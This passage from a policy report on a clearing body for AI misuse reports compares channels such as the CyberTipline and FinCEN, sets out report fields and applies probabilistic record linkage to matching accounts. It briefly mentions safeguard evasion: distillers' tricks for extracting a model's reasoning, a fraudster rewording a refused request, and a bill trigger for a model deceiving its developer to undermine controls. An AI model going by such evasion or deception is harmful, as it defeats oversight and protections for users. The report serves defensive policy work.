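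The details listed in the code also differ from those in a suspicious activity report. Developers should describe the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and their own response. The list does not include the customer's name, phone number or payment card. The AI Office could compare reports from different developers, but neither the act nor the code gives it that task.

### Bills in Congress

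Two House bills would create a federal duty to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) explains that developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about a model's dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Commerce would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

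The "dangerous activity" in that headline mainly means activity by the model. Commerce would set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts, so it might decide that some misuse by customers counts as a safety incident. But the planned recipients include congressional leaders, who do not investigate individual fraud, which suggests that the purpose is to keep the government informed about what models can do.

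Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with sponsors from both parties. It would require a report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of any of four triggers. Three concern the safety of the model and require no harm: unauthorised access to its weights, the model deceiving its developer to undermine controls, and loss of control of the model. The fourth concerns actual harm, so a customer's misuse would have to do damage before it triggered a report, as in California.

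The bill would replace the states' rules on incident reporting, so one federal office would receive reports that might otherwise go to California and New York, making them easier to compare. However, the bill specifies only a few items for each report and leaves the rest to later regulations. It also gives the office no power to demand documents, which an FIU can do, so the office would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to add.

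### How the channels compare

No channel in the table does everything an FIU does. The first row shows American bank reports for comparison. The table leaves out reports of child sexual abuse material because they go through a separate system, which is much closer to the financial model.

| Channel | Recipient | Content | Obligation | Personal identifiers | Cross-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
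| Suspicious activity reports | FinCEN | Suspected crime by customers | Legal duty | Yes | Yes, mostly through searches |
| Published threat reports | Anyone | Selected cases of misuse | Voluntary | Rarely | Only if a reader spots a link |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Model flaws, attacks on models, dangerous capabilities | Voluntary | Possible for attackers | No routine matching announced |
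| Forum work on distillation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Attempts to copy models | Voluntary | Likely | Likely, but only for copying |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury and CISA | Software flaws | Voluntary | Not needed | Yes, of flaws |
| SAFE (proposed) | The exchange and affected organisations | Security incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Not in the draft principles | Of causes |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Homeland Security and companies | Threats to AI security | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
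| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Legal duty | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | Legal duty | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office | Serious incidents | Legal duty | Not required | Not required |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and incidents | Proposed duty | None described | None described |
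| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | Critical safety incidents | Proposed duty | Left to regulations | None described |

The EU's AI Office probably comes closest to an FIU in its legal powers. Developers that offer their models in Europe must report to it wherever they are based, including, in principle, Chinese companies that no American industry group is likely to admit. It can also demand information from developers, but only to check whether they are obeying the AI Act. To work like an FIU, it would need reports of misuse that hasn't yet caused serious harm, identifiers for the customers involved, and the authority to use both to look for the same person at another company.

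## Child-safety reporting as a working precedent

Competing online companies, including AI developers, already send reports about their users to one American non-profit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 1998, NCMEC has run the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual abuse material and other online exploitation of children and makes them available to the police. Companies have a legal duty to report, as banks do, and the reports can identify the user. None of the channels that developers use for other kinds of misuse combines these two features.

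### From the company to the police

If a user uploads an illegal photograph of a child to a chatbot, the developer must report it "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it, under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone contacts a child for sexual purposes. A company may also report a crime that seems planned or imminent, but it isn't required to do so or to look for abuse. The rule for banks is stricter, because "reason to suspect" is enough to require a report.

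The company has to give its contact details and report the facts. The law lets the company decide whether to include almost everything else, such as the user's name and location and the photograph itself.

When the report arrives, NCMEC's software checks whether analysts have seen the photograph before. It compares hashes, which are short codes computed from files that work like fingerprints. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel is altered, but a perceptual hash stays similar when the picture is cropped or compressed, so the software counts two perceptual hashes as a match if they are close enough. A looser threshold for matching catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

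If the photograph is new, an analyst can label it with details such as the child's approximate age, and the software will recognise it next time. This saves a lot of work. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, fewer than half of the 29.4 million images companies sent that year were unique, and pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times. NCMEC also shares a list of 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which can choose to search their services for the files. Analysts review a file at least three times before adding it to the list.

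Police want to link reports about the same person, which hashes can't do when the pictures differ. Someone has to notice, for example, that reports from two companies contain the same email address. NCMEC has made progress with this, but the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, which summarises a 2024 study, describes the pace as slow. Police forces also use different case software, which may not show them that two reports belong together. The AI proposal depends on matching suspects across reports, and even the closest precedent for a clearing body does this less well than it matches files.

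NCMEC then tries to work out where the user is and passes the report to the police there. About 77 percent of the 2025 reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, and NCMEC has links with police in 170 countries and territories. It classes a report as a "referral" if the company has given the police enough information to act on, and as "informational" if the report has too little detail or many people have already reported the picture. In 2025 there were 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. The total exceeds the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received, perhaps because some went to more than one country. NCMEC also marked over 53,000 reports as urgent.

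### What AI developers send

The CyberTipline receives more than four reports for every suspicious activity report FinCEN receives. Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. AI developers account for a small but growing share. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and its report for early 2025, from Anthropic (2026), and from letters to the Senate from Fernández (2026), on behalf of xAI, and from Amazon (2026).

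| Company | Period | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June 2025 | 75,027 |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 15,079 |
| xAI | 2025 | Over 135,000 |
| xAI | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | Over 127,000 |
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | 1,098,047, nearly all later retracted |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies' products, because a company that searches harder finds more and companies divide their cases into reports differently. The earlier reports that xAI resubmitted with more detail concerned 28,255 users, which suggests about five reports per user. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends putting everything about one user or incident into a single report. But in the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported almost exactly as many pieces of content as it filed reports, so it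 probably still files most items separately.

Most of Anthropic's reports involve material that is easy to detect. Hash matching, which finds copies of known abuse images, produced 12,614 reports, while a classifier (a program trained to recognise abuse images nobody has catalogued) produced 2,018. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or a child in imminent danger. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that OpenAI also reports requests, so a user can be reported to the CyberTipline for asking for something the model refused to produce.

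### The surge of 2025

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Criminals appeared to be producing abuse images with AI on an enormous scale. In July 2025 the *New York Times* put the number of these reports for the first half of the year at 485,000, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet.

About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and none concerned an AI-generated image. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the 2024 study, traces the misunderstanding to the reporting form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies tick it when a user generates an abuse image, when a user uploads an old one to a chatbot, or when they find abuse images in training data.

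Amazon's reports were about training data. The company had scanned material from the public web before training its models on it, and had set a loose threshold for matches to avoid missing anything. When its staff later reviewed the year's 1,098,047 matches, they confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest.

Even the correct matches were of little use to the police at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaint that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable, because Amazon gave no location or suspect. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports also lacked the file and its hash. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack detail. NCMEC, however,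 told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Both accounts can be true, since warning NCMEC about missing detail did not mean telling it that some reports would be wrong.

Without Amazon, the categories that NCMEC published for 2025 add up to about 330,000 reports:

| What the report described | Reports |
|---|---|
| A user engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
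| Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what | Over 133,000 |
| A user uploading a file and typing prompts to try to create abuse images | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse files in training data | Over 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |

This is still about five times the total for 2024, so the increase in reports was real, although some of it may reflect better detection. The second row is the most worrying for anyone designing a clearing body, because in about 40 percent of these reports the company said AI was involved but NCMEC couldn't tell how. In June 2026, three years after NCMEC began counting reports with a "generative AI nexus", US senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking it to define the term.

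The companies have since improved their reports. NCMEC had found more than 90 percent of xAI's 2025 reports impossible to act on. It met xAI's staff and, when that wasn't enough, escalated to X Corp. By January 2026 xAI had resubmitted the reports, and its new ones include names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to eight companies in April. By August all eight had made changes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), and Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them. xAI had started fixing its reports months before Grassley's letter, although the committee credits him with the changes. Meta likewise says it has made over 100 technical improvements since May 2024, which NCMEC's complaint had ignored.

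NCMEC cannot order a company to fill in a field on a report. It relied on meetings, a published list of poor reporters and, eventually, a Senate committee. A clearing body without a regulator's powers would probably have to use similar methods, and it might not have support from legislators.

### Why the police struggle to choose

For the 2024 study, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement and civil society, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Interviews are good for finding where a system goes wrong, but they can't show how often it does. Many interviewees considered the CyberTipline enormously valuable, and according to the study, it leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders.

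The main problem was triage, or deciding which reports to investigate first. An officer may have two reports that each describe a man uploading one illegal picture. One leads nowhere, and the other leads to a child whom the man is abusing at home, but nothing in the reports tells the officer which is which. The study gives three reasons why this is so hard:

- Many companies send poor reports. Some won't spare engineers to fill in the form's fields properly, and staff who know how to write a good report leave.
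- NCMEC pays less than technology companies, which hire away its technical staff, so improvements to its software come slowly.
- Because of two court rulings, NCMEC hesitates to tell companies what to look for, and the police may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed.

Delay made things worse, because companies had to keep the evidence for only 90 days and had often deleted it by the time an officer asked for it. The REPORT Act extended this to a year (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*). It also dealt with some of the liability fears that had kept cloud companies from working with NCMEC. An industry group has also published a free guide to writing reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting systems, a job that will take several years.

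The REPORT Act also shows that a new legal duty can bring in far more reports, a large share of them poor. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 percent in 2025 and reports of enticement by 158 percent, to 1.4 million. NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies previously had no duty to report. But it found problems with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports in these two categories, many of which the police could not pursue. This pattern resembles the defensive reporting that banks admit to.

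Nobody knows how many CyberTipline reports lead to an arrest. Pfefferkorn listed this among the gaps that remained in 2024, and NCMEC's report for 2025 doesn't give a figure. Police send feedback on some reports. They found over 80 percent of the Snapchat reports they commented on unusable, though officers may be more likely to comment on a bad report than a good one.

### Lantern

Companies can also warn each other directly. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, launched a programme called Lantern for this purpose in November 2023. A man who grooms children may meet a girl in an online game, persuade her to move to a messaging app and store her pictures with a third company. Each company sees only what happens on its own service. Through Lantern, the game company can share a signal, such as his email address or username, and the others can search for it on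 their services. Signals can also be hashes, web addresses or code words that groomers use.

No state body receives the signals. A signal is only a reason to look at an account, so each company is supposed to investigate and apply its own rules before it acts. A company that finds illegal material must report it to NCMEC in the usual way. The separate investigations protect users from one company's mistake spreading automatically to the others, provided the companies actually carry them out.

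In the pilot, the file-hosting service Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. This count shows that the addresses were useful to Meta, but not how many of the accounts Meta would have found anyway or removed by mistake.

Some AI companies already belong to the Tech Coalition, the alliance behind Lantern. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* lists NVIDIA and Stability AI as members, and the leader of OpenAI's child safety investigations sits on the coalition's board. Membership doesn't by itself mean that a company takes part in Lantern.

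Lantern supports the AI proposal's claim that companies should pool what they know, but weakens its claim that they need a national body to do it, because competitors can exchange identifiers through an industry group. However, companies agree about child abuse to an unusual degree, and they may find it harder to agree on which political campaigns or security tests count as misuse.

### A known image and a chemistry question

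The CyberTipline shows that rival companies will report identified users to one organisation on one form, and that this can work across borders. Its best tool, hash matching, is much harder to transfer to AI misuse. A known abuse image is unlawful in itself, so once analysts have classified it, every company can use its hash to find copies without guessing what the user intended.

Hash matching doesn't work for requests for help with chemistry. Someone who asks a chatbot how a common pesticide affects the nervous system may be a student, a farmer whose dog is ill, or a poisoner. A hash of the poisoner's question would miss him if he changed a word, and it would also match any student who typed the same sentence. The developer has to judge the request from its context, such as what else the person asked and whether they tried to get round a refusal.

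Hashes could still help where misuse involves a file. If two developers report accounts that uploaded the same piece of malware, the match is worth investigating, although one of the accounts may belong to a security researcher studying the malware. Most fraud and influence operations would need other kinds of evidence.

Child-safety reporting is also weakest on context. Many of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking were unusable, and NCMEC criticised Snapchat and Discord for leaving out information the police needed to understand reported chats. Most AI misuse reports would similarly depend on context, and few would include an illegal image that could serve as evidence without it.

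The developers would also have to decide what is serious enough to report. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 750 for every report it sent to NCMEC, and later reversed 42,000 of the bans on appeal. Many bans presumably have nothing to do with serious harm, since Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from an unsupported country. If it sent a misuse report for every ban, Anthropic alone would send the clearing body more reports in six months than FinCEN receives about suspicious activity in two years.

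## What developers would have to put in a report

A report has to contain enough detail for the clearing body to compare it with others, so saying only that a developer has banned a fraudster is not enough. Including the customer's name, card details and full conversations would make matching easy, but the customer may be innocent and a competitor could learn a lot about the developer's business. A workable form would require something in between, and could have five layers.

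| Layer | What it can match | What it shows about the user | What it shows a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category and confidence | Nobody by itself, but it narrows the search | What the developer suspects them of | How much misuse of each kind the developer finds |
| Indicators, such as domains and malware | Operations that share websites, servers or tools | Usually little | Not much |
| Account identifiers: email, phone, payment and network data | Accounts held by the same person or group | Who they are and roughly where | Who the developer's customers are |
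| Behaviour over time | Operations with the same unusual habits | What they work on, and when | What the developer monitors |
| Excerpts of prompts and outputs | Reused instructions and text | Their plans, and often other people's data | What the model can do and how its safeguards fail |

### Harm category and confidence

The clearing body would use the category to decide which reports to compare. Anthropic sorts its recent cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. Two reports of fraud may have nothing else in common, so a shared category isn't enough to link the people behind them.

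The form needs separate confidence ratings for the harm and for each account's part in it. Anthropic found a group in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones, and linked nine accounts to it, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work. A single "high confidence" label for all nine would put those eight under the same suspicion as the ninth.

### What indicators can match

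Indicators are the easiest layer to share. For the network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published three web domains, the network address of a proxy server and the names of two app packages. Any developer could search its records for these without learning who the customers were. Anthropic published them openly, which suggests they have little commercial value to a rival.

Identifiers such as domain names work best for linking cases when an operation needs a public presence. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which looked independent but shared the same hosting. If another developer had a customer writing articles or making logos for one of those sites, the domain name alone would connect the two cases.

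Indicators such as file hashes can go out of date quickly. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they didn't, so a hash of an earlier version would not match the new one. Indicators may also belong to victims, since the same group broke into companies that ran hotel Wi-Fi networks and redirected guests who were using those networks.

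Some misusers leave no indicators. Anthropic found a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work produced study plans and data analysis but no website or malware. If the same researcher had taken the more dangerous questions to another company's model, the only link between the two developers' records would have been the subject, which many legitimate virologists also study.

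### Why matching people usually needs identifiers

Hersman's proposed AI threat fusion center would have companies share suspicious actors' patterns, high-risk prompts and outputs, and evidence of foreign targeting, but "not identifiable user logs or proprietary information". The draft principles for the SAFE exchange don't mention identifiers. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to understand threats and improve safeguards, because a company can learn from a dangerous prompt without knowing who typed it.

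Hersman's list makes much less sense for finding one person at two companies. A phone number is more useful for that than a page of prompts, so a clearing body would want nearly the opposite list. The two aims can be partly reconciled. A developer could report a phone number and a payment card without sharing what the customer wrote, and it may be possible to compare identifiers in encrypted form. But nobody can link accounts by phone number if the rules keep phone numbers out of the system.

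Identifiers are also less reliable than they seem. The first pool of accounts that Alibaba used to copy Claude had disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary homes. The bird flu researcher used a private email service, an automatically generated username and a rented American server. Searching another developer's accounts for the same email addresses would probably have found neither Alibaba nor the researcher.

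Even careful operators reuse some details, though. Anthropic linked the reseller behind the poxvirus application to a group of accounts it had already banned, because both had logged in through the same proxies. The clearing body would have to weigh each kind of match differently. A shared phone number is fairly strong evidence of a link, but thousands of strangers may share the address of a popular VPN, a service that hides a user's location.

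This layer is the most valuable to a rival, which could use an email address at a large manufacturer to identify a company to approach. The damage would be much smaller if only the clearing body saw the full report and told developers about matches with their own customers, whom they would already know.

### Behaviour over time

Sometimes only the sequence of requests is suspicious. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic describes each request as mundane, but together they showed a plan to get European goods into Russia despite trade controls. A report would have to include the sequence, because no single request would persuade an investigator.

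Behaviour is also the best way to link operations that share no identifiers or indicators. Some influence operations fed Claude the same files of political instructions, almost word for word, in hundreds of sessions. The French agency always demanded the same output format, with exact character limits and three or four links per article. If two developers reported the same instructions in that much detail, an analyst would have good reason to suspect a single operation.

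However, sessions from unrelated groups may share a distinctive pattern because the groups use the same tool. Several unrelated groups used PentAGI, a publicly available framework for running attacks with AI agents, or something derived from it.

Developers will worry that this layer shows how they catch people. If a developer reports that it flagged a customer for opening 40 accounts from one network in an hour, anyone who sees the report learns that 40 is too many, and a leak would help other fraudsters. The developer can avoid most of this risk by reporting the 40 accounts without mentioning what triggered the alert.

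### Excerpts of prompts and outputs

A short excerpt can describe misuse more specifically than a category such as "cybercrime", which could cover many different acts. For example, a request to write a ransom note to a named hospital is hard to misread. Excerpts also let the clearing body check the developer's judgement.

Transcripts of conversations can expose people who have nothing to do with the misuse. Anthropic found working login details for a Russian government database among the requests that DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude. A fraudster's prompts may contain a list of victims with their addresses and bank balances. Developers would need to remove such details or describe the conversation in their own words, quoting only a line or two.

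Excerpts can also reveal a model's weaknesses. One company that was trying to copy Claude sent it more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. If a misuse report quoted a successful trick, an attacker who read it would not have to repeat that search. The developer needs to report only that the user got past a safeguard, and can disclose the flaw through the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement already covers jailbreaks.

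### What developers know about their customers

Banks must verify their customers by law, so they can usually put a real name on a suspicious activity report. AI developers mostly don't have to verify theirs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting the banks' rules for companies that rent out computing power, which had no such duty in the United States at the time. The scheme was meant to identify people who train powerful models and would not have covered someone who only asks a chatbot for help.

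What a developer can put in a report depends on how the customer reaches the model.

For a free user, the developer may have only an email address or phone number, network data and the conversations, with no payment card. One person can also easily open many free accounts. An Iranian who built malware to spy on other Iranians divided the work among free Claude accounts registered to 16 separate organisations, each with a single user.

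**API customers** are often businesses that build a model into their own products. If a student misuses a homework app that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI knows the company behind the app but may not know the student. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that it can block one user instead of the whole business. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells businesses to hash the username or email address they use as the identifier, and to send a session number for people who haven't logged in.

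OpenAI can therefore report that user 7c41 of the homework app asked for malware, but another developer may be unable to recognise user 7c41. Two apps would produce the same code for the same student only if both hashed the same email address in the same way. In most cases the clearing body would have to ask the app for the student's details.

**Users behind a cloud reseller.** Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Claude and OpenAI models through its Bedrock service. For Claude Fable, AWS keeps customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, according to its *Data retention*. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic its software has flagged, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS does not share either set of records with the model's developer.

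AWS therefore holds both the evidence and the customer's account. It already files its own reports with NCMEC when it finds child abuse images. A reporting duty that applied only to the company that trained the model would miss this traffic, so the duty would have to cover whoever keeps the records.

**Customers whose data is not retained.** Some businesses, such as banks and hospitals, can't let an outside company store their data. OpenAI offers them zero data retention and deletes their prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a newer system that looks for patterns across such a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. When the system raises an alert, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI could fill in the top layer of the form and name the business, but the business would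 have to volunteer the rest.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum data retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. After customers objected, Anthropic designed a compromise that it plans to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers will be able to keep the data in their own cloud storage, and that Anthropic's software will scan it and send the alerts to the customer. In the meantime, eligible customers can use some of these models with no retention.

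Alerting the customer should work well when a criminal has stolen the customer's API key, since the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works badly when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the alert goes to the suspect. Developers limit these arrangements to eligible businesses, which should keep out most criminals, but the virus research platform reached Claude through a service of this kind.

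Even a developer that keeps data may not keep it for long. If Anthropic deletes a conversation after 30 days and another developer's warning arrives on day 40, the prompts will be gone unless Anthropic has already opened an investigation.

### Identity checks for the riskiest abilities

Developers do ask for identification from some people who want models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for security specialists, whose work often involves requests that a model would normally refuse. OpenAI says individuals need a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key for logging in. The identity check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations apply separately and must explain their professional use. For its biology programme, OpenAI asks applicants for a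 verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission.

Anthropic checks some ordinary accounts too, such as when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks individuals for a government ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents. Anthropic promises not to share this data beyond its fraud prevention partners unless a valid legal process requires it. Under the current terms, a clearing body therefore could not expect to receive the data voluntarily, even though a verified name would be one of the best identifiers.

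A verified name can also belong to someone other than the person using the account. In another scheme, the criminals who attacked about thirty AI companies sent victims to a fake page that relayed a real identity check. Once the victims had proved who they were, the criminals took over the verified session. Most misusers in the published cases had ordinary accounts, so these checks give developers the best information about customers who have agreed to be checked.

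### What is serious enough to report

Developers ban accounts too often for a ban to be the threshold for reporting. A better threshold would resemble the test American banks use. The developer would file a report when an employee has reviewed the account, has reason to suspect serious harm or preparation for it, and can find no reasonable innocent explanation.

In one clear case, an affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents and one stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The AI developer can identify the victim and the crime, and should report at once.

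In one borderline case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and software to design new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines. But some of the toxins cause paralysis, and the research was part of a state-supported programme in a country whose work in this area has raised concerns among other governments. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions and does not claim that the researcher meant harm.

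If the same person had asked another company's model how to spread a toxin through the air, both developers would want to know. But a report would put a scientist who may be working on painkillers into a file of suspects. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to keep its own record and release it only if another developer reports the same person.

*Innocent.* A hospital hires a security tester to try to break into its records system. The tester asks a model to scan the servers for outdated software and write code that gets past the login page. The requests look much like the criminal's, but the tester is working under a contract with the hospital, so the developer should not file a report.

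Security testers can be hard to tell from criminals. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. Evidence of legitimate work counts in a user's favour but can't prove that they aren't a criminal.

### Why developers need the same definitions

The Frontier Model Forum warns that if definitions are vague, companies will interpret them differently and their reports won't be comparable. The most basic problem is deciding what to count, as it already is with reports to NCMEC. Alibaba's first pool of accounts would result in one report if a developer filed per operation, but nearly 5,000 if it filed per account.

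Developers would also have to agree on whether a refused request counts, what "high confidence" means and when two accounts belong to the same operation. The Breakout Scale is already a useful common measure for influence operations. It has six categories for how far an operation's content has spread. Anthropic put the French agency's sites in Category Two because their content never spread beyond the agency's own network. It assigned Category Four to a Russian operation that broadcast on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Different companies can apply such a scale fairly consistently because it depends on things outsiders can observe.

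Before publishing any totals, the clearing body could give every developer the same 20 sample cases and ask which ones they would report and how they would classify them. If one developer reported 18 and another reported six, the difference between their annual totals would be weak evidence of a difference in actual misuse.

### A fictional report

The developer in this example, Larkfield AI, its customers and the bank they impersonate are all invented.

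| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | LF-0417, filed 12 November 2026; one operation, three accounts |
| Harm category | Fraud: impersonating a bank |
| Confidence | High that it is fraud; medium that one group controls all three accounts |
| Indicators | Domain name "harbourtrust-login"; hash of an uploaded web page template |
| Phone | +44 7700 900142, used to verify two of the accounts |
| Email | Three addresses from a disposable email service |
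| Payment | One virtual card, used for all three accounts |
| Network | 203.0.113.45, probably a VPN |
| Behaviour | Accounts opened within 20 minutes on 28 October; 40 to 60 text messages drafted per account each weekday; after a refusal, the user removed the bank's name and tried again |
| Excerpt | "Tell her the savings aren't safe and she has to move them today." |
| Held back | 212 names and phone numbers of possible victims; the wording that got past the safeguard; the rule that triggered the alert |
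| Action taken | Accounts banned on 10 November; records preserved |
| Not known | Whether anyone lost money; who owns the phone |

Suppose another developer has reported a customer who built a login page for the same domain. The shared domain suggests that both customers worked on the same fraud, even though their email addresses differ. If their phone numbers also match, they are probably the same person or close associates. If not, the other customer may be a freelance web designer who thought the client was a real bank.

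## How reports from competing developers could be matched

Two accounts at different companies may share a detail because the same person opened both, or by coincidence. A clearing body would have to accept some uncertainty to make more than a few matches, but treating every shared detail as a link would connect many unrelated people. Statisticians face the same problem in record linkage, which joins census or hospital records that have no common identifier.

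### How much a shared detail proves

The most widely used method comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. National statistical agencies are among its users, according to *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023). The method compares two records field by field and gives each field two probabilities:

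- m is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person.
- u is the chance that it agrees by accident, when the records belong to different people.

Agreement on the field multiplies the odds that the records belong together by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally below one. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains Fellegi and Sunter's proof that, for given error rates, ranking pairs by these ratios leaves as few pairs undecided as possible.

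Suppose two developers each report 20,000 accounts. Any account on one list could match any account on the other, so there are 400 million possible pairs. Of these, 200 are true matches, or one in two million. Both developers record a payment fingerprint, a code that stands for a payment card without showing its number. The probability that the fingerprints agree is 0.6 for a true match (m), because people sometimes use a different card, and one in a million for any other pair (u).

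A shared fingerprint therefore multiplies the odds of a true match by 600,000. Because the odds started at one to two million, they rise only to 0.3 to 1, a 23 percent chance. A one-in-a-million coincidence happens about 400 times in 400 million pairs, while the true matches produce only 120 shared cards.

Suppose the two accounts also share a network range, a block of neighbouring internet addresses. For this field, m is 0.3 and u is 0.001, so the shared range multiplies the odds by another 300. The chance of a true match rises to about 99 percent if the two fields are independent. The last row of the table shows what can happen if they aren't.

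| Pairs | True matches | Accidental matches | Chance that a pair is a true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 200 | About 400 million | 0.00005% |
| Same card | 120 | 400 | 23% |
| Same card and network range, independent | 36 | 0.4 | 99% |
| Same card and network range, half of the accidental card matches due to resellers | 36 | 200 | 15% |

Even when the two details are independent, requiring both would make the clearing body miss more than four-fifths of the matches, because only 36 of the 200 true pairs share both. It could instead have analysts look at all 520 pairs that share a card, which is a manageable number. About one in four of those would be true matches.

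Fellegi and Sunter's method, described in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016), allows for this kind of review by using two thresholds. The computer links pairs above the upper threshold and rejects pairs below the lower one, and people check the rest. Choosing the thresholds is partly a matter of judgement.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If u for the card were one in 100,000, the 23 percent would fall to 3 percent. The clearing body could estimate u by comparing random pairs of accounts, since the two accounts in nearly every pair would belong to different people. It would also need a higher u for very common values, such as the address of a popular VPN.

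Estimating m is harder because it requires pairs that really do match. According to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), statisticians use an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It estimates how likely each pair is to match, calculates m and u from those estimates, uses m and u to improve the estimates, and repeats until the numbers settle. With only one true match in two million pairs, the algorithm could easily settle on the wrong answer, so the clearing body would need some confirmed cases to check the result against.

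Criminals can also lower m by changing their details. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams sent by message, found the same web domain in messages from 13 scammers. But one scammer gave a new cryptocurrency address for each request and said each was valid for only 30 minutes. Two developers that dealt with this scammer an hour apart might have no address in common.

### Shared networks and resold cards

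The 99 percent figure holds only if strangers who share a card are no more likely than other strangers to share a network. This is often false for AI accounts. A reseller may pay for many customers' accounts with one card and send all their requests through the same network. Criminals can also sell a stolen card number to several buyers, who may use the same proxy service.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If a proxy network like this had accounts at two developers, thousands of pairs of accounts, one at each developer, could share a payment card and an IP network even though different people were using them.

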